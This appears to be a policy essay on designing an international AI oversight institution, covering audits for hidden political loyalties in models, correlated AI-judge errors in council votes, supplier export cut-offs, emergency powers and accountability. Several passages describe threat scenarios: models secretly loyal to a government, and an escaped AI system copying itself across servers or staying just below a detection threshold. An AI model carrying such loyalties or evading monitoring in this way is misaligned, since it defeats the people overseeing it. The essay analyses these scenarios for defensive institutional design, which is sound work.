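Audits are currently better at checking a specific suspicion than at ruling out every possible loyalty. When Lamerton and Roger gave the auditors both the politician and the trigger, the fixed techniques produced loyal behaviour in 18% of attempts, compared with 4% to 8% when they substituted other politicians. China could use the same kind of comparison to test whether an American model favours the US president. But testing 200 possible beneficiaries in 500 situations, with 20 conversations for each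 combination, would take two million conversations. A smaller random sample could easily miss a rare loyalty. If the loyalty appeared in one of every 10,000 conversations, 1,000 random tests would miss it about 90% of the time.

AI auditors could make this work cheaper, but they can share the faults of the models they examine. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had language models mark other models' answers. The markers overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, because they accepted wrong answers that they would also have given. The main auditor of a model should therefore not be another model from the same supplier.

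### When nine members trust one AI

A council can make a wrong decision even if its AI is honest. When members made mistakes independently, an unjustified action had about a 0.006% chance of passing under the six-of-nine rule. Suppose instead that all nine members rely on the same AI, which wrongly reports a threat in 5% of harmless cases. Each member approves the proposed action with probability 0.9 after a false report and 0.1 otherwise.

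- In the 5% of cases with a false report, at least six members approve 99.2% of the time. This contributes 0.05 × 0.992, or 4.96%.
- In the other 95%, the action passes 0.006% of the time. This contributes 0.95 × 0.00006, or about 0.006%.

The total is about 5%, nearly 800 times the original figure, so a council of nine is hardly safer than the AI alone. Raising the threshold to seven approvals would only reduce the total to 4.7%, and even requiring unanimity would only reduce it to 1.9%, while blocking 61% of justified actions. The 90% approval rate assumes that members defer heavily to the AI, so a council that checked the AI's reports would do better.

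A shared AI also makes the council more likely to fail to act when action is justified. If the AI misses 5% of real threats, the chance of this failure rises from 0.8% to 5.8%.

Suppose instead that every member has its own AI, and that each AI is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others. A member then approves an unjustified action with probability 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1, or 14%. The chance that at least six of the nine members approve it is 0.04%, less than a hundredth of the chance with a shared AI. But if all nine AIs made their mistakes in the same cases, the chance would be 5% again.

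### How often models make the same mistakes

Research on AI judges (language models that assess texts) suggests that different models' errors are far from independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven companies to classify 1,000 pairs of sentences, for example by whether one contradicted the other. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

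Correlation measures this overlap. It is 0 if one model's mistakes are unrelated to another's and 1 if the two always fail together. The average between Kohli's models was 0.39. A standard formula converts the correlation, ρ, into the number of independent judges that would provide as much information as n correlated ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

For the nine models, this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise it above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9% of cases. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, so some errors may have been reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

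Better models still tend to make the same mistakes as each other. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two chatbot answers was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent models would. The errors of leading models from different companies were about as correlated as those of three models from Google.

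Other tests also suggest that different models tend to make the same mistakes. On one collection of multiple-choice questions, Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. In a small exploratory test in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), four models from two companies all got the same six of 46 difficult science questions wrong.

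To apply these correlations to the nine-member vote, suppose that the nine AI systems are either all right or all wrong in a fraction ρ of cases, and that they err independently in the rest. An unjustified action then passes with probability ρ × 4.96% + (1 − ρ) × 0.04%.

| AI systems behind the nine votes | Correlation of errors | Unjustified action passes |
|---|---|---|
| Nine independent models | 0 | 0.04% |
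| Nine models as correlated as the mix of leading and small open models in Hossain and colleagues | 0.19 | 1.0% |
| Nine models as correlated as Kohli's | 0.39 | 2.0% |
| Nine models as correlated as GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 2.8% |
| One shared model | 1 | 5.0% |

Separate models would still be worth having, since even the most correlated group nearly halves the risk. But none of the tests involved detecting threats in network data, where the overlap could be larger or smaller. Hossain and colleagues found that when a few models share a weakness, the average correlation can fall even as the majority vote becomes less reliable. They recommend measuring shared mistakes on a set of examples with trusted answers before choosing how to combine the votes. An institution could build such a set from past incidents and exercises.

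### One model, several, or each member's own

A single model shared by all members is the cheapest option and the easiest to audit, and it gives every member the same analysis. But if members use it for everything, a flaw in how it handles one kind of dispute will affect detection, briefings and negotiations.

Different models could check the AI's work instead. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of leading models and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five open models to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the open models were right only 66% of the time, and the mixed group's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of GPT, Claude and Grok alone (91.5% against 93.3%).

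Weaker models may therefore be more useful for flagging possible errors than for voting. If one model's assessment of a threat differs from the main AI's, an analyst could check the evidence before the council votes. For 98.4% of the questions in the Colombian test, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer, even though the majority was often wrong. Analysts would still have to work out which model was right, and frequent disagreements could overwhelm them.

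Choosing models by company is a poor way to get independent errors. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compressed the answers of 38 models in pairs. A compression program shortens text by finding repeated patterns, so two models whose answers compress well together probably produce text in similar ways. On questions unrelated to the compressed answers, the most different pairs had a shared-failure score about 48% lower than the most similar pairs. The overall relationship between similarity and shared failure was modest, and Tieman and Markou did not test whether choosing models this way improves a group's decisions.

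Members might prefer to bring their own AI because they know who built it, but most countries would have to rent one. Suppose six of the nine members rent the same American model. If that model wrongly reports a threat, an unjustified action will pass 63% of the time even if the other three members' systems are right. A voting rule meant to guard against AI errors should therefore consider how many different models support a proposal, as well as how many members do. Using separate models helps much less if they all read the same falsified log.

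The supplier's nationality matters more for hidden loyalties than for honest mistakes. An American and a Chinese model may both misread the same traffic, but they are unlikely to be secretly loyal to the same government. For a similar reason, Forethought recommends that armed forces use AI from several independent projects. If the American and Chinese models both reported a threat from a Brazilian data centre, Brazil would have less reason to suspect a plot, though it should still demand to see the evidence.

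### When a government cuts off the supplier

The most capable AI systems come from a few companies in the United States and China, so those two governments have a lot of influence over which systems an institution could use. The US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows how quickly a government can use that influence. Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June 2026. It covered all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own employees.

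National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Anthropic objected that the security problem was narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the export licence requirement in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Access began returning on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

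Anthropic's other models remained available, so an agency that had prepared an older one as a backup could have kept working. That backup would not have helped if the order had covered the whole company or every American supplier.

| Remedy | If the company withdraws | If its government forbids use | Against a hidden loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy of the model for the agency | Works if the agency has the chips and engineers to run it | Works only if the copy is beyond that government's reach | No help, since the copy has the same loyalty |
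| Several suppliers | Works if the agency can switch quickly | Works only if they are in different countries | Disagreement between models may expose it |
| An open model on the agency's own computers | The company cannot take it back | Hard to stop if the computers are elsewhere | Anyone can examine the weights, but perhaps not the training data |
| A model that member states build and own | No company to withdraw | Depends on where the data centres are | Members can inspect everything, but staff could still plant one |

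Export controls could stop an escrow agent from releasing a model to the agency that needs it. The licence requirement that Lutnick's letter lifted had covered exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. During the 18 days the requirement was in force, an escrow agent in Geneva might have needed an American licence to give Fable 5 to an agency in the same city. The agency would be safer if it already had a copy and the treaty barred the supplier's government from restricting its use. The copy would need regular updates, and it would give thieves another target unless its key was split among members.

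The suppliers' location affects how likely the agency is to lose its AI. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that each month a supplier has a 2% chance of an outage and each government has a 1% chance of cutting off every supplier in its country. With one supplier, the agency has about a 3% chance of losing its AI. Adding a second supplier in the same country reduces this to about 1%, because one government order can still stop both. With one American and one Chinese supplier, the risk is about 0.09%, provided that the two governments act independently. But a trade war could lead both to impose restrictions at once, and either government might refuse to let the other country's model process its data.

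An open model would let the agency depend less on both governments. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, small open models performed much worse than the leading models, but these tests do not show how well the best open models would perform. Attackers could also download the model and practise evading it, so the agency would need to keep its detection rules and additional training secret.

Public ownership gives members the most control over training, but is the most expensive option if the system has to match the best commercial models. A smaller publicly owned model for checking alarms would cost far less. Forethought advises against merging AI development into a single project unless necessary to reduce other risks, because a few people inside the project could gain too much power. If states do build one, Forethought recommends dividing authority within it and sharing its capabilities with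 outside parties.

The agency should practise using whichever backup it chooses. Staff could switch off the main model for a day without warning, measure how many planted threats the backup misses, and report the result to all members.

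## Acting fast in an emergency and handing the power back

An impartial AI system with a working backup helps little if the council meets too late. If the number of copies of the escaped AI system doubled every hour, ten copies would become 640 after six hours and about 41,000 after twelve. If the number doubled only once a day, twelve hours of debate would add about four copies. When the first alarm came, nobody would know how fast the copies were spreading.

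In May 2017 WannaCry, a program that locked files and demanded payment, spread around the world and disrupted British hospitals. An independent researcher bought a web address, which stopped it by the evening, as Wilkinson and colleagues recount. No international body had the jurisdiction or a prepared procedure to respond. Wilkinson and colleagues expect talks among many governments to be too slow for an AI emergency as well.

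An institution can respond faster if it lets someone act before the council has met, but that person may then keep the power. In November 1979, US president Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency after Iranian students took American diplomats hostage. The hostages came home in January 1981. Under American law, such an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, but successive presidents kept renewing this one, and it was still in force in November 2025.

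### Who declares, acts, extends and ends

The Iranian case went wrong partly because the person who held the extra powers also decided whether they were still necessary. A designer can avoid this by giving four decisions to different people. The table shows one way a nine-member council and its technical body could divide them. No institution has tried this arrangement.

| Decision | Who makes it | Who can stop it | If nobody responds |
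|---|---|---|---|
| Declaring the emergency | The director of the technical body, after consulting the affected governments | A majority of the council | Only ordinary powers apply, such as a six-hour pause |
| Acting | A separate response chief, using measures from an approved list | The duty officer or a majority of the council | Each measure ends at its time limit |
| Extending the powers | The council, with new evidence each time | Enough members to deny it the necessary votes | The powers lapse |
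| Ending them early | A majority of the council | Nobody | The powers last until their next expiry date |

The Roman Republic split some emergency decisions among different people. In a crisis, the Senate could ask the two consuls, who normally governed, to appoint a dictator with vast military and police powers. A consul could not appoint himself, so he had little reason to exaggerate the danger. The dictator served for at most six months and depended on the Senate for money. About 90 men held the office over 300 years, and none overstayed. Sulla and Caesar later revived the title without the time limit, so the limit worked only as long as powerful Romans respected it.

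### A larger majority for each extension

A fixed limit like Rome's can end the powers while the danger continues. The American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a more flexible rule in 2004 for democracies that face terrorist attacks:

1. The government may act alone for at most one week if the legislature is sitting, or two weeks if it is not.
2. A simple majority of the legislature can then continue the emergency for two or three months.
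3. The next two months need 60% of the votes.
4. The two months after that need 70%.
5. Every further two-month period needs 80%.

Ackerman expects emergency powers to have wide support right after an attack, when people are frightened, and wants them to become harder to extend as the fear fades. A government that knows it will soon need opposition votes to keep these powers has a reason to use them cautiously, but also a reason to hide its mistakes. He therefore gives opposition members a majority on the oversight committees and immediate access to all documents.

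He would also prevent a government from letting its powers lapse for a day and starting again with a simple majority. If an emergency lapses when the requirement is 80%, a new one needs 80% at first. The requirement falls to 70% after two months and then keeps falling.

The next table applies Ackerman's percentages to a council of nine. As in the earlier voting examples, each member independently has a 0.9 probability of supporting a justified extension. In the last column, the country that hosts the dangerous cluster and two allies always vote against the extension.

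| Share needed | Votes out of nine | Justified extension passes | With three members always opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | 5 | 99.9% | 89% |
| 60% | 6 | 99% | 53% |
| 70% | 7 | 95% | Never |
| 80% | 8 | 77% | Never |

The host and its allies could therefore end the emergency at the third vote, however strong the evidence. Ackerman wants minorities to gain this kind of power, but he is thinking of opposition parties, whereas the host has a dangerous data centre to protect. Barring the host from voting would help only a little. At 70%, the council would need six of the remaining eight votes, so everyone except the two allies would have to agree. At 80%, it would need seven, so the two allies could still end the emergency.

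An AI institution could deal with this by capping the requirement at a level where a member and two allies cannot block the vote. The rule does not work in a council of two, like the one in the MIRI draft treaty, because there is no level between half the votes and all of them.

Ackerman designed his rule for attacks that frighten a country without threatening its survival, so he worries most about lasting damage to freedom. Ending emergency powers too early would do less harm after such an attack than it would with an engineered pandemic or an AI system that nobody can recall. Even Ackerman criticises the limit in Poland's constitution, which allows 90 days and a single extension of 60, because officials are tempted to break the law when an emergency legally ends while the danger continues.

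Other critics reject special emergency regimes altogether. In *The anti-emergency Constitution*, a reply to Ackerman, Tribe objects to constitutional gaps in which those in power do whatever they think will save the nation. Ackerman concedes that officials may use an emergency procedure for middling crises simply because it exists. But if the rules contain no procedure, officials will probably improvise one when they need it. An AI institution could at least keep its emergency powers narrow enough to limit the harm from overuse.

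### Expiry dates and closed lists

A sunset clause ends a power on a fixed date unless somebody renews it. Supporters of the power therefore have to win a vote to keep it, even if its opponents do nothing.

Some well-known sunset clauses achieved little. Britain's Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act within days of the Birmingham pub bombings in November 1974, with a six-month limit. Parliament kept renewing and replacing the act until a permanent law took effect in 2001. In the United States, Congress made permanent 14 of the 16 surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act that were due to expire at the end of 2005. Israel has been in a state of emergency since its foundation in 1948. Each declaration lasts at most a year, but a simple majority in parliament can renew it.

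These cases are famous because the powers lasted, so they probably make sunset clauses look less effective than they are. Congress did eventually let some of the remaining Patriot Act provisions lapse in 2020. But an expiry date does little to limit a power if its holder can renew it alone, or if legislators can renew a whole package without examining its parts.

A closed list sets out the only actions officials may take in an emergency and the maximum duration of each. For an AI institution, the list could allow staff to pause a cluster for up to six hours, demand a company's logs and cut a named network link. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest similar powers for national governments, including rapid requests for data and temporary restrictions on operations, subject to judicial limits.

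A closed list is weak because nobody can foresee every useful measure. Buying a web address would probably not have been on any government's list before WannaCry. The council could therefore allow an extra measure for a single crisis if seven of its nine members agreed. Adding it permanently should wait until the crisis is over.

### Thirty days in the MIRI draft

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, if inaction poses a security risk, the director-general of the technical body may immediately change only three things: the limits on training computation, the size of chip cluster that people may run without monitoring, and the boundaries of forbidden research. The changes expire after thirty days unless the council, where the United States and China each have a veto, approves them.

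Suppose researchers discover a training method that needs a tenth of the usual computation. On 1 March the director-general lowers the limit from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP. If China approves the new limit but the United States does not, the limit returns to 10^24 FLOP on 31 March, even though the new method still exists. A company that expects the two countries to disagree can postpone its training run until April.

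Cutting the permitted cluster size could fail in a similar way. If the director-general lowered the limit from 16 H100 chips to eight, the owner of a 12-chip cluster would have to split it up or move it to a monitored building. That could easily take a month, and the owner would have a reason to delay.

A change could also last more or less than thirty days. The draft does not stop the director-general from issuing the same change again on day 31, and either country could probably veto it on the first day. Because the article refers to "changes" rather than stricter limits, a director-general might also use it to relax a limit, for example by arguing that a member urgently needs to train a defensive system. Negotiators could solve these problems by allowing only stricter limits, forbidding repetition without new evidence and protecting each change from vetoes for its first few days.

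Orders to pause a training run have no expiry date, so unless a council member vetoed one, the staff could pause a single company's training run for longer than they could change a limit for everybody.

Neither rule would stop an AI system that had already escaped, because lowering a legal limit affects only people who intend to obey it. To stop the system, the ten governments would need to switch off particular machines within hours.

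### Health emergencies

The World Health Organization (WHO) has more experience of declaring international emergencies than any comparable body. Its director-general declares them under the International Health Regulations. A committee of experts advises on whether an emergency exists, what countries should do and when the emergency is over (WHO, 2023). The committee includes an expert nominated by the affected country. The director-general does not have to follow the committee's advice.

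| Emergency | Declared | Ended | How the decision went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polio | May 2014 | Still in force in late 2025 | Repeated reviews kept it going for over 11 years |
| Ebola in West Africa | August 2014 | March 2016 | Guinea had reported the outbreak in March 2014, and nearly 1,000 people had died by August |
| COVID-19 | 30 January 2020 | May 2023 | The committee had met a week earlier and could not agree |
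| Mpox | July 2022 | May 2023 | The director-general declared it although most committee members were opposed |
| Mpox, second emergency | August 2024 | September 2025 | The committee still supported it at its fourth meeting |
| Ebola in Congo and Uganda | 17 May 2026 | Recommendations updated in November 2026 | The director-general declared it before the committee met |

The most recent case was the first in which a WHO director-general declared an emergency without waiting for the emergency committee (WHO, 2026). Congo announced the outbreak on 15 May. The director-general consulted the health ministers of Congo and Uganda and declared the emergency on 17 May. The committee met on 19 May and agreed with him, and the first recommendations followed on 22 May. An institution that uses AI could likewise let its director declare an emergency first and have others review the decision within two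 days.

A quick declaration did not contain the outbreak. By 20 May there were almost 600 suspected cases and 139 suspected deaths. On 18 August, *WHO chief says Ebola outbreak in DR Congo remains 'public health emergency'* (Bir and Taştan Sevinç, 2026) reported 2,325 deaths, the most Congo had ever suffered from Ebola. The virus had spread before anyone detected it, no approved vaccine existed, and fighting had displaced many people. Nobody can tell how many more would have died if the director-general had waited.

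An emergency declaration may also change little, as COVID-19 showed. WHO could not enforce anything, and according to Wilkinson and colleagues, national responses varied widely as a result, from voluntary measures in Sweden to strict quarantines in China.

A WHO emergency declaration continues until the director-general ends it. But WHO's temporary recommendations to countries lapse after three months unless he renews them, according to the American Society of International Law's *Standing Recommendations under the International Health Regulations (2005)*.

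The three-month limit seems to make reviews happen on time. In the Ebola emergency, the committee met again on 18 August, four days before the first recommendations would have lapsed, and WHO (2026) announced another update in November. WHO's *Second Meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee On the Epidemic of Ebola* (2026) labels each updated recommendation as new, modified or extended, so readers can see what has changed. An AI institution could use the same labels to keep its council from renewing a long list of restrictions without looking at each one.

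WHO can also keep useful measures after an emergency ends by replacing temporary recommendations with standing ones, as it did for COVID-19 and mpox. The regulations set no maximum duration for standing recommendations, but the director-general gave both sets an end date. The COVID-19 recommendations ran until April 2025, almost two years after the emergency ended. An AI institution could use a similar step to turn an emergency limit into an ordinary rule. This should require the same vote as any other permanent rule, or it would become an easy way around the limit's expiry date.

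WHO's director-general can have so much discretion partly because his recommendations are not binding. Some governments wanted to remove the word "non-binding" from the definitions, according to WHO's *Proposed amendments in accordance with decision WHA75(9)* (2023), but the final text kept it. An official who could switch off computing clusters would need much stricter limits.

Member states of the World Health Organization adopted amendments to the International Health Regulations on 1 June 2024. The amendments added a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". Having two levels lets an official raise an alarm without claiming that the worst has happened. In May 2026 the director-general decided that the Ebola outbreak did not reach the higher level.

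The amendments to the International Health Regulations bind every member that does not object by a deadline. The WHO resolution that adopted them confirms each country's right to reject them or enter reservations. This opt-out rule made the change faster than a new treaty would have been, but it could not bind the most powerful member, the United States, which rejected the amendments in July 2025. They took effect for most other countries that September.

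### The UN's emergency platform

UN secretary-general António Guterres proposed a broader arrangement in 2021 and published the details in March 2023. If a shock such as a pandemic or a collapse of the internet affected many countries at once, he would convene an "emergency platform" of governments, UN agencies, companies and others. It would exist for a limited period and have no permanent staff. Guterres asked the General Assembly for standing authority to convene it, so he would not have to wait for a vote in each crisis.

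Some governments objected that the UN Secretary-General's proposed emergency platform would let him decide what counted as a global shock. They also feared that it would intrude on their sovereignty or duplicate the work of existing UN bodies. In the Pact for the Future, adopted in September 2024, member states asked him only to consider ways of improving the UN's response to such shocks, within his existing authority and in consultation with them.

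The platform could have brought people together but not ordered a government to do anything. States will probably be even more reluctant to let an official hold standing authority over their data centres. They might be more willing if the AI institution's treaty defined an emergency precisely and allowed the director to use only a few short-term measures.

### Automatic triggers

Members could agree that certain measures take effect whenever a measurement crosses a set level, instead of trusting an official to decide. The World Bank tried this in 2017 with its pandemic bonds. Investors bought $320 million of the bonds, which paid high interest. If an outbreak met certain conditions, the investors would lose some or all of their money, and the bank would give it to poor countries to fight the disease.

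The World Bank's pandemic bonds paid out only if an outbreak met set conditions, which included a minimum number of deaths, spread to more than one country, continuing growth and a wait of 12 weeks from the start of the outbreak. The Ebola outbreak in Congo from 2018 to 2020 killed more than 2,200 people, but the bonds paid nothing because too few people had died in a second country. For COVID-19, the bonds and related insurance contracts paid about $196 million, but the outbreak was not confirmed to have met the conditions until April 2020, about 11 weeks after WHO declared an emergency. Critics, including the former World Bank economist Olga Jonas, objected that the scheme paid too late to stop an outbreak early. The bank did not issue a second round.

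During the 2026 Ebola outbreak, by contrast, WHO's director-general approved $3.9 million from an emergency fund within three days of his declaration. The sum was much smaller and did not come from investors who could dispute the payment, but the case shows that a person with discretion can be faster than an automatic rule. The bonds were slow because their designers chose strict conditions.

Stock exchanges use much faster triggers. On 6 May 2010, as American share prices collapsed within minutes, an automatic mechanism stopped trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, and prices then began to recover. The pause was so short that a false alarm would have done almost no harm.

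A badly chosen trigger can make an emergency worse. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that closed its stock markets for the day after a fall of 7%. Regulators suspended the rule after it closed the markets twice in the first week. Many analysts thought investors had rushed to sell before the markets closed, which made prices fall faster. An escaped AI system that knew what level of copying would trigger emergency powers might copy itself more quickly as it approached that level, or stay just below it.

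The table compares a trigger based on an AI system's reading with a human declaration.

| | AI reading | Human declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Seconds or minutes | Two days for Ebola in 2026, over four months in 2014 |
| False alarms | Frequent if the system is sensitive | Fewer if people check the evidence, but they may defer to the AI |
| Manipulation | Falsified logs, or activity just below the limit | Pressure from governments or companies |
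| Unforeseen dangers | No response if the danger does not match the conditions | People can recognise a new kind of danger, but may disagree about it |

Serious threats are rare, so even an accurate AI system would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a real threat appears once every five years, and the AI has a 95% chance of detecting it but also raises a false alarm on 1% of ordinary days. It would raise about 18 false alarms in five years, so about 95% of the automatic pauses would be mistakes. If every pause lasted six hours, the affected clusters would lose about 110 hours over the five years. Members might accept that, but they could not accept 18 mistaken orders to wipe a data centre.

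Suppose analysts spend half an hour checking each alarm before anyone acts, and they reject 80% of the false alarms but also 5% of the real ones. Mistaken pauses fall from 18 to about four. But if the copies double every hour, their number grows by about 41% during the check. Pausing the cluster first and checking during the pause avoids this growth but causes more short interruptions.

People can also ask whether an alarm makes sense. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. He was right, but another officer might have believed the system. This is a reason to let an AI warning start a short pause but have a person decide whether to declare an emergency.

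### One incident, hour by hour

In an invented incident that combines these rules, the institution's AI detects suspicious traffic early on a Saturday from a cluster of 2,000 servers in country D. D is one of the council's nine members and may speak but not vote. A first extension needs four of the other eight votes. Later extensions need new evidence and five votes, so D's two closest allies cannot block them alone.

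| Time since the alarm | What happens | Who can stop it | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | The AI announces a six-hour pause of the cluster, except for servers that hospitals use | The duty officer, within ten minutes | The pause starts |
| 0:10 | The pause starts, and all members receive the alarm and the raw records | The duty officer, or five of the eight voting members | The pause ends at 6:10 |
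| 1:30 | D says that a medical company is making a backup. Analysts who have not read the AI's summary find logins that a backup would not explain. The director declares an emergency | Five of the eight | There is no emergency, and the pause ends at 6:10 |
| 5:00 | The council votes on a three-day extension. Five members approve, two refuse and one cannot be reached | Five members who do not approve | The pause ends at 6:10 |
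| 30:00 | Inspectors from two countries find copies of an escaped AI system on 40 servers. The response chief releases the other 1,960 | The director, if the inspectors may have missed copies | All the servers stay paused until 78:10 |
| 77:00 | Six members approve another week for the 40 servers | Four members who do not approve | The 40 servers restart at 78:10 |
| Day 6 | After a separate council vote, D's technicians save the evidence and wipe the servers, with a person giving each command | The council before the vote, or the person giving the commands | The copies stay paused until the extension ends |
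| Day 10 | Nobody asks for another extension | Five members, if they have new evidence | The pause and the emergency end |

If the traffic had really come from a backup, the director would not have declared an emergency. The company would have lost at most six hours, and the duty officer could have restarted its servers sooner.

The weakest point comes at 6:10, when all 2,000 servers would restart with the copies still on them if the council could not meet. An attacker could force the restart by disrupting the members' communications. If the pause instead continued until the council ended it, an attacker or the staff could prolong it indefinitely by keeping the council from meeting.

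A limited exception would reduce both risks. If fewer than five of the eight voting members confirmed that they had received the alarm, the pause could continue for another six hours, but only once. Each member would also need someone who could answer at any hour. The International Health Regulations already require each country to have a contact point that WHO can always reach. In an AI institution, the person on call would also need the authority to vote, or a way to reach a minister with that authority at any hour.

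## Holding the institution to account

In the invented incident in country D, the owners of 1,960 servers that held no copies of the escaped AI system lost almost 30 hours of computing. They would want to know why the pause lasted so long and whether anyone will pay for their loss. Votes and vetoes cannot help them, because these restrain the institution only before or while it acts. Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, use this timing to distinguish checks and balances from accountability, which exposes, judges and punishes conduct afterwards. The prospect of punishment may also lead officials to behave better.

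### Who can demand an explanation

Grant and Keohane describe two competing views of who may judge and penalise officials. Officials answer to whoever gave them their powers under the delegation model, and to the people their decisions affect under the participation model.

Under the delegation model, the institution would answer to its nine member states, so the server owners would have to persuade D's government to complain for them. Under the participation model, the owners could complain themselves. The same disagreement explains why World Bank officials, who answer to governments, feel closely supervised, while critics who want them to answer to poor people call them unaccountable.

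Participation is hard to organise worldwide because nobody has settled who counts as affected. Grant and Keohane point out that if being affected were enough, anyone who buys petrol could take part in the meetings of OPEC, the oil exporters' group. An AI treaty could give a right of complaint only to the owners of machines that the institution stops and to people who suffer injury or loss as a direct result.

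The standard used to judge officials matters as much as who judges them. A director who is an agent of the member states fails by disobeying them, whereas a trustee owes a duty to the purpose of the office and may be right to disobey. For example, if the United States asked the director to ignore a dangerous American laboratory, refusing would be wrong for an agent but right for a trustee. The trustee standard suits this institution better because its largest members are also the ones it most needs to watch. Reviewers should judge officials on what they could have known at the time. Otherwise, a duty officer would be punished for every sensible pause ordered in response to what turned out to be a false alarm.

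Grant and Keohane list seven accountability mechanisms that operate in world politics. The last column of the table applies them to an AI institution that has legal immunity and relies on secret evidence.

| Mechanism | Who judges, and with what penalty | Would it work here? |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Superiors can end a subordinate's career | Yes, unless the superior is at fault |
| Supervisory | Member states can limit the body's powers or remove its head | Yes, if the council sees the raw evidence |
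| Fiscal | Funders can cut the budget | Yes, but mostly for the largest payers |
| Legal | Courts can restrict powers or punish | Not directly, because of immunity. Courts may still review what governments do on the body's behalf |
| Market | Investors and customers can leave | Hardly for the institution, more for its AI supplier |
| Peer | Similar organisations can stop cooperating | Weakly, because they cannot check secret evidence |
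| Public reputation | The public and other organisations can lose respect for it | Weakly, until the evidence comes out |

Immunity largely blocks legal accountability, secrecy weakens pressure from peers and the public, and markets have little influence on the institution. That leaves mainly the mechanisms that powerful governments control. Grant and Keohane similarly argue that existing multilateral organisations are more accountable than companies or campaign groups, but chiefly to powerful states. The evidence that they are more accountable is mixed. A 2003 rating of 18 organisations, which Grant and Keohane cite, found no significant difference in overall scores between the three types.

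### Kadi and the secret evidence

On 17 October 2001 a committee of the UN Security Council put Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list of people linked to Osama bin Laden. Every UN member had to freeze his money. Nobody showed him the evidence or told him the reasons. He could not sue the Security Council, so he challenged the European Union regulation that put the listing into effect.

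In 2005 the EU's lower court ruled that such regulations were in effect immune from review. It checked only whether the Security Council had broken the most basic rules of international law, according to Diritti Comparati's *Kadi II, or the happy ending of K's trial*. The higher court reversed that ruling in 2008 and annulled Kadi's listing. The European Commission then gave him a summary of the reasons and listed him again, but the lower court annulled the new listing in 2010. The UN removed him from its own list in 2012, as FDD's *Europe's Top Court Rejects Sanctions Against Saudi Businessman* (2013) reports. In July 2013 the higher court rejected the final appeals because the authorities had produced no evidence for their allegations.

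The 2013 judgment also set out how judges should treat secret evidence. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court dismisses the appeals against the General Court’s ‘Kadi II’ judgment* (2013) gives these rules:

- The authority has to prove its reasons. The person does not have to disprove them.
- The authority cannot use secrecy as an argument for keeping evidence from the judges. If it does not produce the evidence, they decide without it.
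- The judges decide whether there is a good reason to keep the evidence from the person. If there is none and the authority still refuses to disclose it, they ignore it.
- If there is a good reason, the person may receive a summary, and the judges consider whether the evidence is worth less because the person could not answer it.

An AI institution could adopt all four rules. But Kadi won only because the Security Council's sanctions against him were implemented by an EU regulation, which a court could annul. If the institution could stop a cluster directly, for example by withholding the signatures its chips need, there might be no national decision for a judge to annul. The treaty should therefore either require a government order for every lasting measure or create a court that can review the institution itself.

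### The Ombudsperson

The Security Council responded to criticism of its list in December 2009 by creating an Ombudsperson, who reviews requests for removal. Since 2011, the Ombudsperson's recommendation to remove someone takes effect after 60 days unless the committee unanimously rejects it or a member refers the case to the full Security Council. A single hostile government on the committee therefore cannot keep a name on the list.

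By September 2024 the committee had decided 102 cases through this process and granted 71 requests, or about 70% (Malanjum, 2024, *Letter dated 27 September 2024 from the Ombudsperson*). Some of those 71 listings may have been justified when they were made, because the Ombudsperson assesses whether a listing is justified now. The rate also may not represent all listings, since people with strong cases may be more likely to apply.

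The Ombudsperson's access to evidence is uneven. The office has 22 agreements or arrangements with governments for seeing classified information, but seven states did not reply in the two cases it completed in the six months before the letter. Since June 2024, applicants have received the Ombudsperson's full report with only security-sensitive passages blacked out. But the process is slow. One man who came off the list in August 2024 had waited 14 months. A delay that long would ruin a company if its servers were off the whole time.

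The EU's judges considered their own review more necessary because the Ombudsperson could not provide effective judicial protection, according to European Sanctions' *The ECJ's judgment in Kadi II* (2013).

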